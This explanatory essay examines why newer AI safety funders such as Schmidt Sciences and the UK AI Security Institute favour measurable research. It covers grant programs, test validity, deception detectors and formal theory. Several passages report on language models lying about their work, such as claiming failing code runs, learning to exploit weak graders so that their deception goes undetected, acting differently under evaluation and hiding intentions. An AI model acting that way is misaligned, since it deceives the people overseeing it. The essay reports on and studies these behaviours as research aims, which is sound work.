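# Why newer AI safety funders favour research that mainstream science can assess

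## The funders and what it means for research to be legible

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether because someone misuses them, because they fail where people rely on them, or because they pursue goals that nobody intended. Researchers who work on the last of these problems, called alignment, look for ways to build AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. Some AI safety research resembles ordinary computer science, in which researchers test a model and report its scores. Some consists of arguments about systems that nobody has built yet, and much of that work first appeared on web forums rather than in journals.

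For most of AI safety's short history, its philanthropic money came largely from one social circle, centred on the effective altruism movement. The movement took shape around 2010, chiefly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area, and its members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them came to see an AI catastrophe as one of the gravest risks to humanity when few universities or governments took the idea seriously, and donors in and around the movement funded work on the problem. The largest of these established funders is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Long-Term Future Fund pools smaller donations and often supports individual researchers. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype,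 gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Since 2022 other funders have entered the field, including the philanthropies of Eric and Wendy Schmidt and several government bodies, above all the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These newer funders tend to prefer university recipients, measurable questions and proposals that outside experts can judge. The common conclusion that they shut out researchers with no employer and people doing conceptual work is only partly true. Conceptual work tries to define a problem or reason about future systems before there is an agreed model or experiment.

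### The newer funders

The AI2050 fellowships, the oldest of Eric and Wendy Schmidt's AI programs, began in February 2022 under Schmidt Futures, then their philanthropic venture, which committed $125 million over five years. According to Schmidt Futures' *Fifteen Early Career Fellows Selected to Solve Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), every fellow is supposed to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has turned out hugely beneficial, and ask what problems people solved to get there. Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, chairs the program with James Manyika, now a senior vice president at Google. The program funds individuals, both senior and early-career, rather than an agenda of tasks.

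AI2050 has since moved to Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that the couple founded in 2024, and its yearly cohorts have grown. Schmidt Sciences (2024) named 25 fellows and promised them up to $12 million. Schmidt Sciences (2025) named 28, eligible for more than $18 million, and counted 99 fellows at 42 institutions since the program began. The 2026 cohort again has 28 fellows, with up to $16 million over three years, according to *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (Kohlhaas, 2026). Only part of the $125 million should be counted as AI safety spending, though. The 2025 senior fellows included a chemist who wants to build an AI collaborator for chemistry and an Oxford professor working on historical reasoning by AI, as well as researchers working on secure code or trustworthy models.

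The couple's dedicated safety funding is more recent. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on methods for testing and evaluating large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, contributed computing power, and OpenAI gave access to its models. A further call in April 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), dealt with models that use more computation while answering. The Science of Trustworthy AI program, which appears to succeed these efforts, followed in 2026. Schmidt Sciences describes its purpose as research to "understand, predict, and control risks from frontier AI systems", meaning the most capable systems of the day. Proposals were due on 17 May 2026 and decisions that summer. The call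 sets limits for single grants but no overall budget. A smaller pilot on detecting deceptive behaviour in models ran alongside it.

The UK set up AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it both tests advanced models and gives out grants. The government announced AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, at the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, offering up to £8.5 million, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. "Systemic" here means that the research studies society rather than the model, such as what happens to hospitals, financial markets or power grids once they use AI. The first phase, worth £4 million according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*,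 funded 20 projects from more than 300 applications.

The Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, with £5 million. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* lists misuse of AI, the protection of critical systems and human oversight among the fund's concerns. The press release calls it the first grant fund created under the AI Security Institute, whereas the institute's *Grants* describes the systemic scheme as the first. Both are right, because the institute had changed its name a few weeks before the Challenge Fund launched.

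The Alignment Project is the largest of the three British programs and the closest to the traditional concerns of the AI safety community. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (30 July 2025) put the initial fund at over £15 million, with up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Canada joined at the start through its AI Safety Institute and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports international research groups. Australia's AI Safety Institute, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic and venture funds joined later. By the time of the first 60 awards, the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

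The program may not last in its current form. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August its *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar program that year as "unlikely", with further academic grants to come instead.

| Program | Began | Announced size | Single awards | Announced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2050 | February 2022 | $125 million over five years | up to $300,000 over two years (first early-career cohort) | Schmidt Futures |
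| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million, first phase £4 million | up to £200,000 | UK government |
| AI Safety Science | February 2025 | $10 million for 27 projects | about $370,000 on average | Schmidt Sciences |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | up to £200,000 | UK government |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | AI Security Institute |
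| Science of Trustworthy AI | 2026 | no total given | up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more | Schmidt Sciences |

### Where the word "legible" comes from

People who discuss AI safety funding often say that the newer funders want "legible" research. This sense of the word goes back to the political scientist James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott argued that a state can tax, conscript or plan only what its officials can see from their desks, so states make society easier to see by imposing permanent surnames, uniform weights and measures, and maps of who owns which field.

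James C. Scott's best-known example of legibility, in *Seeing Like a State*, is German forestry. Officials who cared about timber revenue replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which a clerk could count. The first generation of trees grew very well, but later ones did much worse because the planners had cleared away undergrowth, insects and soil life that the trees needed but the records left out. Venkatesh Rao's 2010 essay on legibility and Scott Alexander's 2017 review of the book introduced the term to the blogs that many AI safety researchers read.

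Two of Scott's points about legibility also apply to research funding. First, whether something is legible depends on who is reading it. A long forum post about the goals of future AI may be perfectly clear to a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund and opaque to a professor of statistics. Second, making something legible harms whatever the categories leave out. Other parts of the analogy are weaker, because rejecting a proposal is less destructive than cutting down a forest, and the Schmidts don't have the power of a state.

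Legible research, then, is work whose question, method and author an expert outside the AI safety community can assess by the usual standards of science. This is an analyst's label. None of the newer funders gives it as a criterion, and where the word does turn up in Schmidt Sciences' research agenda it describes the reasoning of an AI model that a human supervisor can follow, which is another matter. The label covers five features:

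1. A recognised institution. The applicant works at a university, national laboratory or established institute that can vouch for them.
2. A track record. The applicant can list earlier outputs, usually papers, as evidence of being able to do the work.
3. A home discipline. The question belongs to a field with its own training, journals and standards, so that there are experts to consult about it.
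4. A testable method. The applicant can say beforehand what they will do and what outcome would count against the idea. A proof that others can check serves as well as an experiment.
5. Openness to outside review. The applicant is willing to put the proposal and the results before people who do not share the AI safety community's premises or its vocabulary.

The qualities that make research legible, such as a testable method, openness to review, an institution, a track record and a home discipline, usually occur together, but not always. Someone working alone without an institution can still have a testable method and be open to review, for example by publishing code and data for an experiment on a small language model. A philosophy professor has an institution, a track record and a home discipline but may never run a test. Schmidt Futures still counted philosophy among AI2050's fields from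 its first cohort. Eva Silverstein, who leads one of the Alignment Project's grants with Surya Ganguli at Stanford, built her track record in theoretical physics, but her project concerns the algorithms that train AI models.

A funder that requires an institutional affiliation will reject an independent researcher however good the experiment, but leaves a professor free to speculate. A funder that requires a testable method can support the independent researcher's experiment, but will reject an essay on the nature of machine goals even if it comes from Yale. People who complain that the newer funders exclude "illegible" work often do not specify which requirement they mean, and evidence that a funder has one requirement is not evidence that it has the other.

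### Three meanings of peer review

"Peer review" needs the same care, since people use it of proposals, of projects and of publications.

All the newer funders that have described their procedure use some form of peer review, in which experts read a proposal before anyone decides whether to fund it. At Schmidt Sciences, staff and external reviewers judge proposals together. For the Alignment Project, AISI drew up a shortlist, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then examined the full applications. AISI reports that the Systemic Safety Grants went through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, which handle ordinary British grants for science and business innovation.

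A project can also be one that peers could check, whether or not any have done so. This depends on the research itself, not on a committee's approval. Silverstein and Ganguli, for example, are developing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, and another laboratory could run the method to see whether it does.

Publication in a peer-reviewed venue is a fact about the result, and it comes last. Schmidt Sciences (2025) pointed to it when it reported that AI2050 fellows had published more than 100 papers and posters in a year, in *Science*, and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* among other places. (The figure mixes papers with posters, so it is not a clean count of refereed articles.)

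None of the three guarantees another. Reviewers may approve a proposal whose results are never published. A report that never appeared in a journal can become a standard reference after hundreds of specialists have scrutinised it online, and Schmidt Sciences' own agenda cites such work, including a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues on getting a model to reveal what it knows. Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call does not list publication among its considerations for judging proposals, although reviewers who must assess a team's expertise will surely look at its papers. So when someone says that the newer funders "require peer review", it is safe to infer only that they have experts read proposals, and the other two claims need separate evidence.

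### How far outside effective altruism

The distinction between established and newer funders is not clear-cut in several places.

The AI Security Institute lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a philanthropic fund from within the AI safety community, among the Alignment Project's backers. Outsiders can't tell how much of the £27 million total it supplied, because the announcement of that total gives a figure only for OpenAI's share.

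Some people also work with both the older AI safety community and the newer funders. One of the Alignment Project's seven expert advisers is Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that grew with Open Philanthropy's grants. The other six include the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and a psychologist from New York University. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led the Systemic Safety program at its launch, the technology news site DIGIT reported, although that program's subject is the furthest from the older community's concerns. Tallinn co-founded that centre. Adam Gleave, an AI2050 fellow since 2025, heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI.

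Schmidt Sciences also sought applicants from the older AI safety community. It posted its 2026 call, with the full research agenda, on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early writing on alignment appeared. The effective altruism opportunities board listed the call as *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* and the pilot on deception as *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. The agenda draws on control theory, contract law and principal-agent economics, but it also cites a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, published without the backing of a recognised institution.

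Critics of inflated claims about AI also receive AI safety funding. The first 27 projects in Schmidt Sciences' AI Safety Science program included one by Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book attacking such claims. A program run purely on effective altruist premises would probably not have made a point of announcing his involvement.

Being outside effective altruism is therefore a matter of degree. The movement keeps no register of members, and many people who have taken its money would not call themselves part of it. Among the newer programs, AI2050, which includes chemists and historians, is probably the furthest from the older community. The Alignment Project is probably the closest, because of its subject, one of its backers and one of its advisers. The Science of Trustworthy AI program probably falls between them, nearer the Alignment Project.

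## How calls for proposals define good evidence

For 2026, Schmidt Sciences set out what it wants from AI safety researchers in two documents. The call for proposals covers the funding, the conditions and common reasons applications fail. The research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), lists the questions the funding is for. The funder does not rule out speculative subjects, and one of its aims concerns AI that outperforms the people supervising it. But anyone who proposes a new test of AI systems has to argue that it measures what they think it measures, and a well-known university laboratory can fail that requirement as well as a writer on a forum.

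### Three aims and two sizes of grant

The agenda is mainly about misalignment, a mismatch between what people intend an AI system to do and what it does. Schmidt Sciences separates two causes. Misspecification means that the developers trained the system on the wrong objective, as when a company trains a chatbot to win its users' approval and it learns to flatter them. Underspecification means that many solutions satisfy the objective and the system learns one that works only in training. For example, a program that has learned to recognise cows by the grass behind them will fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

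Throughout the agenda, "goal" means whatever a system reliably steers toward across situations, judged by how the system behaves under pressure or in new conditions. This definition lets researchers study a chatbot's goals without first deciding whether a chatbot wants anything.

Schmidt Sciences then states three aims. The first is to explain why models trained and tested for safety still acquire goals that fail when conditions change, and to forecast such failures. The second is to build better measurements, along with interventions that change what a model learns and not only what it says. The third is to find ways of overseeing AI systems whose work people can no longer check, and to study the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. One proposed method of oversight is debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Schmidt Sciences says that most work on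 such methods has been theoretical, and that it wants experiments to show when they work and when they fail. This part of the agenda clearly favours experiments but doesn't exclude theory.

Schmidt Sciences offers grants in two tiers, above and below $1 million, that last one to three years. It is most interested in the larger grants, provided that success "would change what the field believes is possible". It expects a strong proposal to take a stand on a few core questions and pursue them deeply, and it prefers collaborations between several laboratories. For the larger grants, it gives priority to projects that are the lead researcher's main work. It therefore wants projects that are both ambitious and clear about what they measure, which are harder to find than projects with only one of these qualities.

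### What makes a test valid

An evaluation is any test used to judge an AI model, such as a set of questions or a simulated office task. A benchmark is an evaluation that researchers publish so that others can run it and compare scores. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* says that many of these tests are brittle, correlate heavily with one another or are easy to train for. It adds that they often fail in long interactions, when models use tools and when conditions differ from those of the test. Section 2.1 of the agenda therefore calls for evaluations that measure meaningful safety properties, predict behaviour in use and stay informative once people optimise for them.

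Little of this is specific to AI. Psychologists and examiners have long had to measure things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or reading ability, and American professional bodies jointly maintain guidelines for this, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. AI researchers borrow from them directly. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), for example, extends such guidelines to AI systems that mark written exam answers.

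Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property, or "construct", it is named after, such as honesty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and warns against narrow proxies that are easy to score. If a laboratory builds an honesty benchmark by asking a model factual questions and counting false answers, a model that knows little will look dishonest. A larger model will look more honest merely because it knows more, so the benchmark measures knowledge. To measure lying, the laboratory must also find out what the model takes to be true, for instance by asking the same question when the model has no reason to lie.

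*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the usual checks on whether a test measures the intended property. Scores should agree with other measures of the same property, and they should not track measures of unrelated ones. An honesty score that rises and falls with a general knowledge score fails the second check. The paper also covers whether a test spans the whole property or only the part that is easy to measure.

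Predictive validity is the degree to which a test result forecasts behaviour outside the test. A model might refuse to falsify accounts in a crude scenario about a made-up company, then falsify a real company's accounts because it can tell the two apart. The test may have accurately captured the model's behaviour in that scenario and still be useless as a forecast. This is why Schmidt Sciences wants to know when models change their behaviour because they are being evaluated, and what evidence would show that a test predicts conduct in hospitals, schools or laboratories.

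The agenda's third requirement is robustness to "teaching to the test". A test that is valid when published can stop being valid once developers train a model to raise its score, because the score can then rise without any improvement in the property it is meant to measure. For example, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that training a model on a weak grader's judgements can increase the share of all its responses that are deceptive and missed by a lie detector, because the model learns to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

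### A worked example: the deception detector

The agenda mentions deception detectors as a case where somebody must decide how much evidence is enough. The following calculation uses invented numbers to show why that is difficult.

A laboratory builds a detector that reads a model's outputs and flags the deceptive ones. In the laboratory's tests, it catches 95% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A company then runs it on 100,000 outputs from a deployed model, of which 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. The detector flags 95 of the 100 deceptive outputs and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so 95 of its 1,094 flags are correct, or about 8.7%.

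In general, the share of flags that are correct is

(catch rate × deceptive share) ÷ (catch rate × deceptive share + false-alarm rate × honest share).

Now suppose the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3% in deployment, because users write in ways that the laboratory's test questions did not cover. The detector flags 2,997 honest outputs along with the same 95 deceptive ones, and the share of its flags that are correct falls by almost two thirds, to about 3.1%.

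The proportion of lies in the test set matters even more. Many test sets contain roughly as many lies as honest answers, because a set with one lie in a thousand would have to be enormous to contain enough lies. The table shows the share of flags that are correct for a detector that always catches 95% of deceptive outputs.

| Share of outputs that are deceptive | Correct flags, 1% false alarms | Correct flags, 3% false alarms |
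|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 77.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 24.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 3.1% |

The rise in false alarms is barely noticeable on a balanced test set, but it determines whether the detector is usable in deployment. If one output in 1,000 is deceptive, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest output in 1,050 for half its flags to be correct. To confirm a rate that low, the laboratory would need many thousands of honest examples resembling the ones in deployment.

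The detector may still be useful even though only 8.7% of its flags are correct. A company that has people read all 1,094 flagged outputs will find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones after reading about 1% of the total. But if the company automatically punishes the model for every flag, most of the outputs it punishes will be honest. Whether the evidence is good enough depends on the decision it is used for, which is what Schmidt Sciences means by asking for "decision-relevant" validity.

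Real detectors are less impressive than the invented one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on AI agents working under pressure. Their probe for falsification scored 0.979 on the usual summary measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen honest one. A reader would take 0.979 for near perfection. Yet with false alarms held to 2% the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and with false alarms held to 1% it caught 18.9%. (The researchers counted false alarms per turn and catches per whole run, so the figures do not fit the formula above exactly.)

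Even the false-alarm rate can depend on a detail of the code. In *Did you lie?* (2026), another team rebuilt a well-known deception probe and could match its published performance only by following the software where it appeared to differ from the paper. The paper described a threshold that 1% of honest responses would exceed. The software instead pooled the scores of all the tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and set the threshold that 1% of those scores exceeded. Both procedures yield a "1% threshold", but only the first directly sets the share of honest responses that are wrongly flagged.

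An applicant who promises Schmidt Sciences a deception benchmark with a high AUROC leaves most of the relevant questions open. To argue that the benchmark is valid, the applicant would have to explain how the team knows its examples are lies and not mistakes, how rare lies are where the detector will run, how often it raises false alarms there, and what happens after a developer trains a model against the detector.

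### Why proposals fail

The call ends with four common reasons why proposals are not competitive. Schmidt Sciences doesn't say how many earlier applications failed for each reason, but readers can work out which projects the reasons exclude.

The funder first rejects proposals that lack a core focus. These include umbrella projects, in which several professors combine their existing interests under the heading of safety, and proposals that touch on every part of the agenda a little. The funder expects the most focus from the largest grants.

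Another reason concerns proposals for tools, benchmarks or evaluations "without a credible validity argument". Their applicants justify a benchmark on other grounds, for example that it is bigger than earlier ones, covers more languages or is difficult for today's best models. None of that shows that the benchmark measures a safety property or predicts anything. Toolkits fail in the same way when their builders assume that any output from the tool is worth knowing.

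Vague methods are another reason proposals fail. Schmidt Sciences wants applicants to replace "we will explore…" with concrete activities, experiments, analyses and baselines (simpler methods that the new one must beat). This rule puts early conceptual work at a disadvantage, because researchers who are still looking for the right question can rarely list next year's experiments. It also excludes a familiar type of academic proposal, in which a respected group asks for three years of salaries to look into an area. A mathematician can still meet the requirement by naming the theorem she hopes to prove and the assumptions she will start from. A philosopher with a definite argument to work through might meet it too, since "analyses" is a broad word.

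Finally, some applicants do not state what would happen if the project succeeded and what anyone would learn if it failed. This problem affects demonstrations, where a team builds something to show that it can, and research so open-ended that no result would count as failure. A project to test whether debate helps a weak judge supervise a strong model avoids the problem, because a negative result would show developers that they should not rely on debate in that setting.

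According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the funder pays for large projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and later years depend on progress toward the goals in the team's own proposal. Research questions in young fields often change, and a team whose question changes halfway through will have to persuade the funder that the change is progress. The funder says it can adapt the terms as circumstances change, so a new direction need not end the funding.

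### Ordinary benchmark papers fall short as well

None of these four reasons concerns the applicant's employer, and requiring a validity argument rules out much of the work that universities produce. In the usual benchmark paper, a team collects several hundred or several thousand questions, runs a dozen models on them, ranks the models in a table and observes that even the best make mistakes. Conferences regularly accept such papers.

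*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of 445 benchmark articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. It found enough problems with common practice to call for new reporting standards and publish a checklist, and it warned that weak links between tasks and the properties they are meant to measure lead to unsupported claims and misdirected research. *Measurement Without Validity* likewise finds that AI evaluation has paid little attention to construct validity. It cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers, of which 83% covered technical performance, 30% evaluated anything centred on people and 15% did both. Those percentages measure coverage, so they don't show how many benchmarks would fail the call's standard, but they do suggest that most researchers test what is convenient.

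A good paper can have sound reasons for not meeting a funder's standard of evidence. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) studies how different kinds of lies appear inside a model. Its main measure is AUROC, a sensible choice for that question because it does not depend on where one sets the threshold for a flag. The paper acknowledges that a detector in real use needs a strict limit on false alarms, but leaves that to future work. If the same study were offered to Schmidt Sciences as a lie detector, it would lack the results under such a limit that the worked example depends on.

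A benchmark paper can therefore be publishable without being fundable under this call. Conference reviewers can usually assess such a paper by checking that it is new, careful and reproducible, but the call adds a requirement from the theory of testing, which many computer scientists never studied. Some are now starting to use it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for instance, applies the checks for agreement and separation between measures to 56 existing benchmarks. The word "credible" leaves a lot to the reviewers' judgement, so it is unclear how strictly Schmidt Sciences applies its own rule.

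### What the call leaves out

The agenda ends with a list of nine subjects that Schmidt Sciences will not consider under the call, though it still allows part of several of them.

| Out of scope | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Projects exclusively on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | A separate pilot program funds them |
| Finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and ad hoc adversarial probing | Allowed if connected to the basic science of robustness |
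| Generic tests of capability | Allowed if clearly linked to a safety property or a decision threshold |
| Product engineering for immediate applications | None |
| Research on fairness, accountability and bias | Allowed if tied to the agenda's questions |
| Policy and AI governance | None |
| Epistemic integrity, such as watermarking and proof of a file's origin | None |
| Direct tests for dangerous capabilities, in weapons of mass destruction or in a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided | Applies to tests that need security clearance or dangerous materials |
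| Model safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs | None |

Schmidt Sciences' list of excluded subjects does not include theory or conceptual work. Most of the subjects on it are easy to measure and for outsiders to assess. A laboratory can count how many jailbreaks succeed, how often a filter lets through a forbidden request, or how many watermarks survive editing, and university researchers regularly publish such counts. Schmidt Sciences therefore did not choose its exclusions by how measurable the subjects are.

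The two documents differ slightly on policy. The agenda excludes policy and AI governance entirely. When applicants asked for examples of "policy-adjacent" work that the program would refuse, Schmidt Sciences gave the narrower example of research that aims to advocate a specific policy or law. An economist who studies how companies respond to safety rules, without recommending any, could seem eligible under that answer but not under the agenda, and would do well to ask.

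### The interpretability pilot

The first exclusion on the list refers to a smaller pilot program that has a different way of getting good evidence. The pilot offers $300,000 to $1 million for one- to three-year projects on detecting deceptive behaviour in language models and steering models away from it. Schmidt Sciences says it might invest much more if it sees signs of real progress.

In the main call, applicants choose what to measure and defend the choice, but in the pilot the funder has already chosen. It defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true, or as the best action. A successful tool must also outperform methods that have no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Looking inside the model adds nothing if asking it a follow-up question catches lies equally well.

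Schmidt Sciences wants tools that work in realistic uses, "moving beyond typical academic benchmarks", and it excludes interpretability research with no clear application to deception. For example, it excludes work on the training objectives of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into understandable parts, if the researchers don't check whether monitoring or steering improves. That rules out a large share of ordinary interpretability research. The funder also welcomes negative results about the methods it wants to fund, which is rare in calls for proposals. It is particularly interested in results that show where ordinary retraining consistently beats steering methods drawn from interpretability.

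The Schmidt Sciences pilot defines deception to include known falsehoods, overconfident claims, selective omissions, agreeableness that overrides truth, evasiveness, manipulative framing and tampering with evidence. A probe that finds known falsehoods may miss omissions entirely, because every sentence in a misleading answer can be true. So a team that reports success against "deception" will have to say which of these behaviours it means.

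In *AgentDecept*, researchers trained a probe on the activity of GLM-4.7-Flash, an openly available model, while it replayed the records of other agents. They then tested the probe on records of Google's Gemini. *AgentDecept* presents the result as complementary evidence for audits of behaviour, and it may be useful for that. But activity inside one model can't show what another model represented as true when it acted. Under the pilot's definition, the probe would be recognising behaviour that looks deceptive, much as an attentive human reader might.

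A competition run alongside these grants puts some of the validity requirements into its rules. *Red Team*, from Schmidt Sciences, Cadenza Labs and NDIF, a research service that gives academics access to the insides of large open models, invites some teams to build collections of model lies and others to build detectors. The organisers define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and they establish its beliefs from consistent answers in situations without direct pressure to lie. One of their examples is a model that sees its tests fail and then announces that its code now runs. Teams that build the collections of lies receive $10,000 and up to $2,000 for computing, with another $15,000 if they deliver what they agreed.

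The detector teams can practise on Liars' Bench, which has 72,863 labelled examples from four models, but the new collections stay private until the competition is over. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains that this blinded design will force the teams to uncover deceptive behaviours that they did not know about in advance. Because teams cannot tune their detectors to examples they have never seen, the results should be a better guide to performance in deployment than scores on a public benchmark. The design is a weaker test of whether detectors would still work if models learned to evade them, because the collections of lies are fixed and no model adapts to the winning detector during the contest.

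The same selection criteria appear in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The call, which offered grants of up to $1 million and closed in August 2026, repeats most of the wording and adds a criterion called philanthropic fit. Applicants must explain why commercial incentives are unlikely to lead companies to solve the problem, so a valid test that a company would pay for does not qualify.

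### Questions that resist measurement

A program built this way may push researchers toward questions they can measure and away from questions that matter more. Applicants who must supply baselines and a validity argument will look for subjects where both exist. Researchers can fairly easily label the lies that current chatbots tell about whether their code runs. Finding out whether some future system would let people switch it off is much harder, because no one can experiment on that system before it exists. If money goes to the first kind of question year after year, students and careers will follow, and a field can become very good at measuring things of secondary importance.

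*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses validity theory to judge the evidence on properties such as situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. It leaves out criterion validity, the check of a test against an established standard, because no such standard exists for any of these properties. Predictive validity, which Schmidt Sciences particularly wants checked, is commonly classed as a form of criterion validity, so that check may be out of reach for now for some of the properties that worry people most.

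However, the agenda also funds work on more basic questions. Section 1.1 begins with the questions of what it means for an AI system to be misaligned and what distinguishes a system pursuing the wrong goal from one that is merely confused. Elsewhere, Schmidt Sciences asks when "goal" is the right concept for predicting a model's behaviour, and under what conditions models act as if they had beliefs. These questions are conceptual in the ordinary sense, because researchers have no agreed model or experiment for answering them.

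A test can have construct validity even when there is no established measure to compare it with. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea for traits that had no such measure, and they looked for evidence in a theory of the trait together with the pattern of results it predicts. Schmidt Sciences allows for this kind of evidence when it asks for indicators that are both tested and grounded in theory, and when it asks what structured arguments would justify trusting a test beyond the conditions in which researchers tried it. Every applicant must also give a plausible argument that the work will reduce risks from advanced AI, and no measurement available today could settle whether it will.

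The Schmidt Sciences agenda makes room for conceptual work mainly as a step toward measurement. Its question about the meaning of misalignment appears under the heading "Operationalizing misalignment", and to operationalise an idea is to turn it into something one can observe. Schmidt Sciences wants an answer that bears on decisions, and it wants to know how researchers could quantify misalignment or set bounds on it. A philosopher who proposes a definition that an experimenter could use next year fits well, but one who argues that misalignment isn't a quantity at all, or who reasons in prose about systems nobody has built, would struggle to name a baseline.

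How much is lost depends on whether findings about present models carry over to more capable ones. Schmidt Sciences is betting that many will. It invites work on training signals that might forecast later failures, and on model organisms, which are simplified settings where researchers make misaligned behaviour appear reliably so that they can study it. This will seem like the right evidence to anyone who expects future systems to fail in the same ways as present ones, only more often or more seriously. Those who expect new kinds of failure will object that a model organism has a construct validity problem of its own, because the researchers who built it decided beforehand what misalignment would look like.

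## What happens to conceptual and theoretical work

Conceptual work and formal theory fare very differently with the newer funders, but people who complain that these funders neglect "theory" often conflate the two. Formal theorists prove results inside an established discipline such as learning theory or economics. For example, a conceptual researcher might argue in prose that an AI system could hide its intentions until it is powerful enough to act on them, while a formal theorist might define "hiding" for a particular class of algorithms and prove that no test below a certain size can detect it.

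A mathematician can referee that proof without believing that AI is dangerous. To referee the prose, she would have to judge whether the scenario is plausible, whether a word like "intention" applies to software, and which objections the writer has overlooked. Another competent referee might disagree with her on every point. The newer funders therefore find the proof much easier to support than the prose. The Alignment Project, which asks for more formal theory than Schmidt Sciences does, is the best example of which theoretical work these funders will support.

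### The Alignment Project's research agenda

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides its research by academic discipline into eleven areas: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, economic theory and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design and evaluation, methods for post-training and elicitation (adjusting a model after its main training and drawing out what it can do), and AI control (preventing harm from a system even if it tries to cause it). They run roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and AISI advises applicants to go straight to their own field. The first five are branches of mathematics, theoretical computer science or economics.

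AISI also posted the agenda on the Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers discuss technical work. There the Alignment Project said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the version for applicants in general, does not include that sentence. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". When applicants asked whether the program preferred theoretical or empirical studies, UK AISI answered "No preference; both are viable" in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

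UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains why the institute wants so much theory. The concept of entropy made information theory far more tractable, and AISI suspects that some intuitive ideas about AI security would have the same effect if someone could state them mathematically.

One example is prover-estimator debate, a version of the debate method in which a strong model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims and another model, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Researchers have proved that in equilibrium, when neither model can gain by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. But their proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. AISI suspects that no faster algorithm will work, and it invites applicants to prove this or find a counterexample. A complexity theorist can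 work on that question without having an opinion about AI risk, and others trained in the field can tell whether it has been answered.

AISI handles the idea of honesty in the same way. Honesty is a weaker property than correctness, because an honest model may still be wrong. The existing theorems guarantee nothing about problems that have no perfect answer, so AISI would like a formal definition of honesty that gives some guarantee there. Its first guess is that a model is honest if no small circuit (a limited amount of computation, of a specified kind) does much better than chance at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The intuition is that the model could have avoided an error that a little computation would expose. Anyone can contribute to this old philosophical question if their definition makes a theorem easier to prove.

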